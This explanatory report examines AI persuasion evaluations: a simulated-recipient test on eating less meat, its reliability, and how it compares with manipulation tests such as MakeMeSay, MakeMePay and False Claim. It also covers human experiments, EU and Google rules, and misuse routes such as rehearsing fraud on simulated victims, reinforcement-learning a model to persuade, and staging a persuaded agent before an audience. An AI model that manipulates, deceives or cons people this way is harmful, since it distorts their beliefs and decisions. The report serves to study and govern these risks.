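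In the meat test, each model had 20 conversations for each combination of persona (easy or hard) and setting (lunch or social media), 80 in all. The table describes all nine tests and gives each test's rank correlation with general capability, which the team measured with one benchmark of knowledge and reasoning and one of instruction following.

| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Correlation with capability |
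|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat | Raise a simulated person's intention to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Subjective Opinion | Increase the recipient's support for a claim about society or politics | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify a given choice between two arguments better than GPT-4 did | Rational | 0.65 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text written by a person more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
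| Benign Request | Talk a resisting recipient into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the recipient to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulative | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and get the recipient to hand over money | Manipulative | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a wrong answer | Manipulative | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a debate with two other agents | Manipulative | Not calculated |

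Mislead Debate's rankings of the models were too unreliable, so the main results cover the other eight tests. The rankings from those eight agree only weakly. Their average correlation is 0.25, and the two most similar tests correlate at 0.73. Across all nine tests, seven models rank first at least once.

Random error could make tests disagree even if they measured the same thing. To correct for this, the team divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. The average correlation rose only to 0.29, below the 0.7 or so that researchers usually expect from two measures of the same thing. The average is imprecise because there are only fifteen models, but even the upper end of its 95 percent interval (0.00 to 0.50) is below 0.7.

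The average agreement was 0.00 among the five models that the team reached through their providers' services: the four most capable models and Mistral Medium 3.5, which ranks seventh. Among the other ten it was 0.35, largely because most tests put the smallest models near the bottom. Five models are very few, and similar models are harder to rank, so another five might have given a different figure. Still, safety rules mainly concern the most capable models, and these results provide no evidence that the tests rank those models similarly.

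### How stable the meat score is

The team measured reliability by splitting each model's conversations into two random halves and correlating their scores. It repeated this 100 times and adjusted the result for the smaller number of conversations in each half. The meat test had a split-half reliability of 0.82, the lowest of the eight tests and just above the usual minimum of 0.80. When the team ran a fifth of the conversations a second time, the rankings from the two runs correlated at 0.64.

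The second figure isn't as bad as it looks, because a fifth of the conversations is only 16 per model. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. For a test one fifth as long, it gives

0.2 × 0.82 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.82) = 0.48,

so 0.64 is rather good. By the same formula, about 160 conversations per model would bring the reliability to 0.90, the level the team had aimed for. That is a modest cost for a simulation.

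The meat test's ranking also agrees fairly well with the average ranking from the other eight tests, with a correlation of 0.61. Only Rationale has a higher correlation, at 0.85.

### Two personas, two rankings

A second problem, which more conversations would not solve, is that the models rank differently depending on the persona. The fifteen models' ranking with the easy persona correlates at −0.30 with their ranking with the hard one, so if anything, the models that did well with one persona did worse with the other.

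Split-half reliability can't show whether the ranking of models depends on the mix of personas, because each random half contains conversations with both. Pooled scores should give a similar ranking when the mix stays the same, but a different mix could change it. In a made-up example, model A raises the easy Recipient's intention by 1.0 points and the hard one's by 0.2, while model B raises them by 0.3 and 0.8. With equal numbers of each persona, A ranks first, with 0.60 to B's 0.55. If 60 percent of the conversations are with the hard persona, B ranks first, with 0.60 to A's 0.52.

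The pooled score also describes neither persona well. If the models' scores vary equally with both personas and correlate at −0.30, the pooled score correlates with each persona's score at

√((1 − 0.30) / 2) = 0.59.

It therefore accounts for only about 35 percent of the differences between models with either persona. If the two personas' scores correlated at 0.80, it would account for 90 percent.

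With fifteen models, the 95 percent interval around the correlation of −0.30 runs from roughly −0.7 to +0.25. The two rankings could easily be unrelated rather than opposed, but they are unlikely to agree strongly enough to justify pooling them.

The missing baseline may contribute to the disagreement. A model with an excellent opening message may bring the easy Recipient close to 7 before scoring begins. The model then has little left to gain, while the same skill could still raise its score with the hard Recipient. Whatever the cause, a meat score should come with separate figures for each persona.

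A recipient that is too easy to persuade could also hide differences among the strongest models. The team did not repeat the meat test with a second recipient.

### Persuasiveness or general capability

The meat test and Subjective Opinion rank the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.56. Both rankings also follow general capability, so the tests may agree because better models do better at most things, rather than because both measure persuasiveness.

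A partial correlation estimates how closely two rankings agree once the part that a third one predicts has been removed. With the correlations of 0.63 and 0.90 from the table, it is

(0.56 − 0.63 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.63²) × (1 − 0.90²)) = −0.02.

The team's own figure, from unrounded numbers, is −0.01. When we control for capability, a model's place on one test does not predict its place on the other.

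The meat test may still measure persuasion. More capable models may persuade better because they understand objections and remember what the other party said. If so, controlling for capability also removes part of the skill that the test should measure. Subjective Opinion also follows capability so closely that controlling for it leaves little of the ranking to compare. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a large 2025 study with people in which larger models lost most of their persuasive advantage once the researchers accounted for basics such as staying on topic.

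A newer model may get a higher meat score only because it is more capable in general. A model that scores well above what its capability predicts deserves more attention, and a team has to report capability alongside the persuasion score to find one.

### Ability and willingness

Claude Fable 5.1 comes first or second on four of the five tests of rational persuasion. It comes last or second to last on the three reliable tests of manipulation because it often refused to take part, rather than because it argued badly. It refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every round of MakeMePay. The team scored each refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt.

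A score of zero for refusals fairly describes the model as people can use it, but it is little evidence of what the model could do if someone got round its safeguards. When the team left out refusals and empty responses, the average agreement between the eight tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34, so uneven refusals account for some of the disagreement but not most of it.

Models also refuse indirectly, which is harder to detect. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined openly, but in 64 percent of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When both kinds of refusal are counted, the share of paragraphs in which a model refused ranged from 12 percent for EXAONE 4.0.1 32B to 84 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Models that refused more often tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.81).

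The combined score can be misleading because a more persuasive model can score lower if it is less willing to argue for a false claim. When GPT-5.6 Sol supported the false claim, it convinced the recipient 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the median model. But it argued as asked in only about 36 percent of its paragraphs, so multiplying willingness by ability gives 0.36 × 0.91, or about 0.33. A model that declined 12 percent of the time and had the median success rate would get 0.88 × 0.63, or about 0.55.

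Even the 91 percent calls for some caution, because a model that declines most false claims may agree to support the more plausible ones, which are easier to argue for. A fairer comparison would use only the claims that every model agreed to support.

Refusals don't seem to have affected the meat test. All 80 conversations for each of the fifteen models remained after the team removed refusals, so the score mostly reflects ability. A model's willingness to argue for eating less meat also isn't evidence that it would be willing to deceive.

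Average agreement is 0.56 among the five tests of rational persuasion and only 0.03 among the three manipulative ones. This is weak evidence that honest persuasion is one skill and manipulation several, because the team tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and some grouping will often look good by chance. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance is about 4 percent if this grouping is considered alone, and 39 percent after correcting for all eighteen. The classification is also debatable, since the team counts Benign Request as rational even though its prompt includes fifteen manipulative strategies the model can use.

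### What happens with people

Current models can persuade real people, regardless of how simulated recipients respond. The most demanding test is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including cash prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. In three of the experiments, participants rated their support for a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation of about 14 minutes. The table shows how much more their support rose than after a chat about a neutral topic.

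| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Most of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by about 4 points.

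The AI lost its advantage and did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote about 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 percent of the variance in persuasive effect. False claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

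The meat score pools canteen conversations and social media threads. The slowed-down AI is the better guide to a canteen conversation, because nobody can speak 300 words in a second, and the unrestricted AI is the better guide to a social media thread. A team could count the checkable claims in its simulated transcripts and see whether they predict the shift in intention as they do in people. If they don't, the Recipient is probably responding to something other than those claims.

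In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, conversations with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and conversations with canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI used concrete information about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

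Most of the effect on opinions faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A new donation decision after about four and a half months showed no effect of either the AI or the human persuaders. All participants were paid volunteers, and people who are free to walk away from a conversation may be harder to persuade.

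Other studies broadly agree. Akbulut and colleagues cite a large 2025 study in which the amount of factual information mattered more to persuasion than personalisation or model size, and another in which AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland with facts and evidence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with real campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative to them.

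This does not validate the meat ranking, because none of the six models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are among the fifteen in the comparison. Running those six through the meat test would be cheap, but with only six models, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.89 or higher to be statistically significant.

### What regulators and developers ask

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The concern is persuasion, deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, especially over several rounds of conversation and where people can't tell they are being influenced. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers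 must always assess under the code.

The code also requires providers to show that a test result is reproducible and that it reflects the model's behaviour outside the test. They must try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a malicious user would. Evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, and enough engineering support to find refusals that might make the model look less capable than it is.

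Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for the model's ability instead. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a plausible result. Google calls this level exploratory and the research behind it nascent. A company representative said in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that Google's new evaluations include human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) also measures how effectively a model manipulates separately from how often it tries to, which avoids confusing ability with willingness. OpenAI has similarly run MakeMePay and MakeMeSay on models before and after safety training.

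The meat scores can't be used to answer the question in either document. Choosing what to eat for lunch is not a high-stakes decision, the task doesn't require deception, and the comparison tested released models with their safeguards in place. No one has established what a shift of, say, half a point in a simulated Recipient means for a person, so there is also no basis for saying how large a shift the word "substantially" requires.

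The test could still serve as an inexpensive early warning. If a new model scores far above its predecessor with both personas, and general capability doesn't explain the rise, the developer has a reason to run tests with people. But a low score doesn't show that a model is unpersuasive. The score could be low because of the choice of persona or because the Recipient gives way to everyone, or the model could persuade through a skill that the test doesn't measure.

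The code lets a provider skip some steps, including independent external testing, if a new model is similar to one already judged safe and scores no higher on light benchmarks. On a manipulative test, a model could score no higher just by refusing more often. The meat test is less prone to this because models don't refuse it. But because the eight tests agree so poorly, a provider that relied on a single test could choose one on which its model scores low.

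### Rehearsing and training on simulated recipients

The Mannheim plan is to test arguments on software before using them on people. A fraudster could do the same, rehearsing on simulated victims at little cost and without anyone reporting the attempt. How much this would help depends on whether the simulation responds as people do, and the evidence so far suggests that it is a poor guide to which arguments work.

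Researchers can also use simulated recipients to train a model to persuade. Cheng and You did this with Llama 3.2 3B using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the behaviour that earns a reward. The reward was the rise in the recipient's support for a claim. Over three rounds, the average gain with the recipient used in training rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. This brought the model close to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B (0.44), but still far below DeepSeek-R1 (1.27).

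The trained model also did better with two recipient models that weren't used in its training. With Mistral 7B, its gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 points, and with Qwen2.5 7B from 0.80 to 0.87. So it had learned more than the quirks of one model, but it may have learned quirks that many models share, since models' judgments of arguments tend to match one another's more than they match people's. Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge whether the recipient's reactions in 149 transcripts were reasonable, but didn't test whether the trained model could persuade any of those people.

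Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example conversations. They withheld the rest partly for privacy and partly because transcripts labelled with how much each person was persuaded could be used to train persuasive models. A simulation like the Mannheim one produces this kind of transcript, with a score for every round. These transcripts are less dangerous as long as the Recipients imitate people poorly. More realistic Recipients would make the method more useful for both health research and manipulation.

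### An audience for the simulated recipient

Someone could also let people watch a simulated recipient change its mind. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested this with 480 people in Japan, in typed conversations about eating regular or balanced meals. One agent tried to persuade the participant, and in three of the four groups it also tried to persuade a second agent, called Yuu, in the same conversation. Yuu raised doubts at first. In two of these groups it changed its mind in the third of five turns, and in the other it never did.

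Participants' own acceptance rose sharply in the turn when Yuu was persuaded. Among those who had chatted with Yuu beforehand, attitudes towards healthy eating improved by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu was persuaded than when it wasn't.

That comparison doesn't show that a persuaded companion adds anything, because the difference may come from the unconvinced companion making people harder to persuade. People with an unconvinced Yuu improved by 0.36 points less than those who faced the persuader alone, so the clearer finding is that a visible sceptic protects people from persuasion. The difference between a persuaded Yuu and no Yuu was not statistically significant, and without the earlier chat, people with a persuaded Yuu improved slightly less than those who were alone.

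The procedure may also have strengthened the effect. Before the conversation, participants practised judging whether an agent had accepted an argument, which probably made them pay more attention to Yuu. They also reported what they wanted to eat, and nobody checked their meals.

The result fits the petition experiment with vegetarians and vegans, in which far more people signed after the moderator mentioned that she had signed. Readers of a social media thread may not know which participants are software, so a staged change of mind could influence them similarly, as could staged doubts about a good argument from several participants.

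### The Mannheim team's view of the risk

Ahnert and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up would work for topics other than meat. They warn that without guidelines and safeguards, people could use such techniques to spread misinformation, promote an ideology or exploit customers. They still consider it essential to publish what models can already do, so that the public debate about governing them is informed.

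They give two main reasons for expecting weaker effects on people. First, persuasion depends on a person's openness to change, so people are unlikely to take up behaviour that they fundamentally reject, especially if they think it is wrong. Second, developers build conversational models to be agreeable.

The second reason has held up well, since people in direct comparisons changed less than their simulated twins. But even if the simulation exaggerates the effect, the effect in people can still be large. The first reason is harder to judge. Among participants who initially opposed a policy in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders, so opposition alone did not protect people much from being persuaded. However, changing one's rating of a policy has no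 consequences for the person and rarely goes against anyone's conscience. The experiments did not test whether a model could talk people into doing something they believe is wrong, and this will remain difficult to test for ethical reasons.
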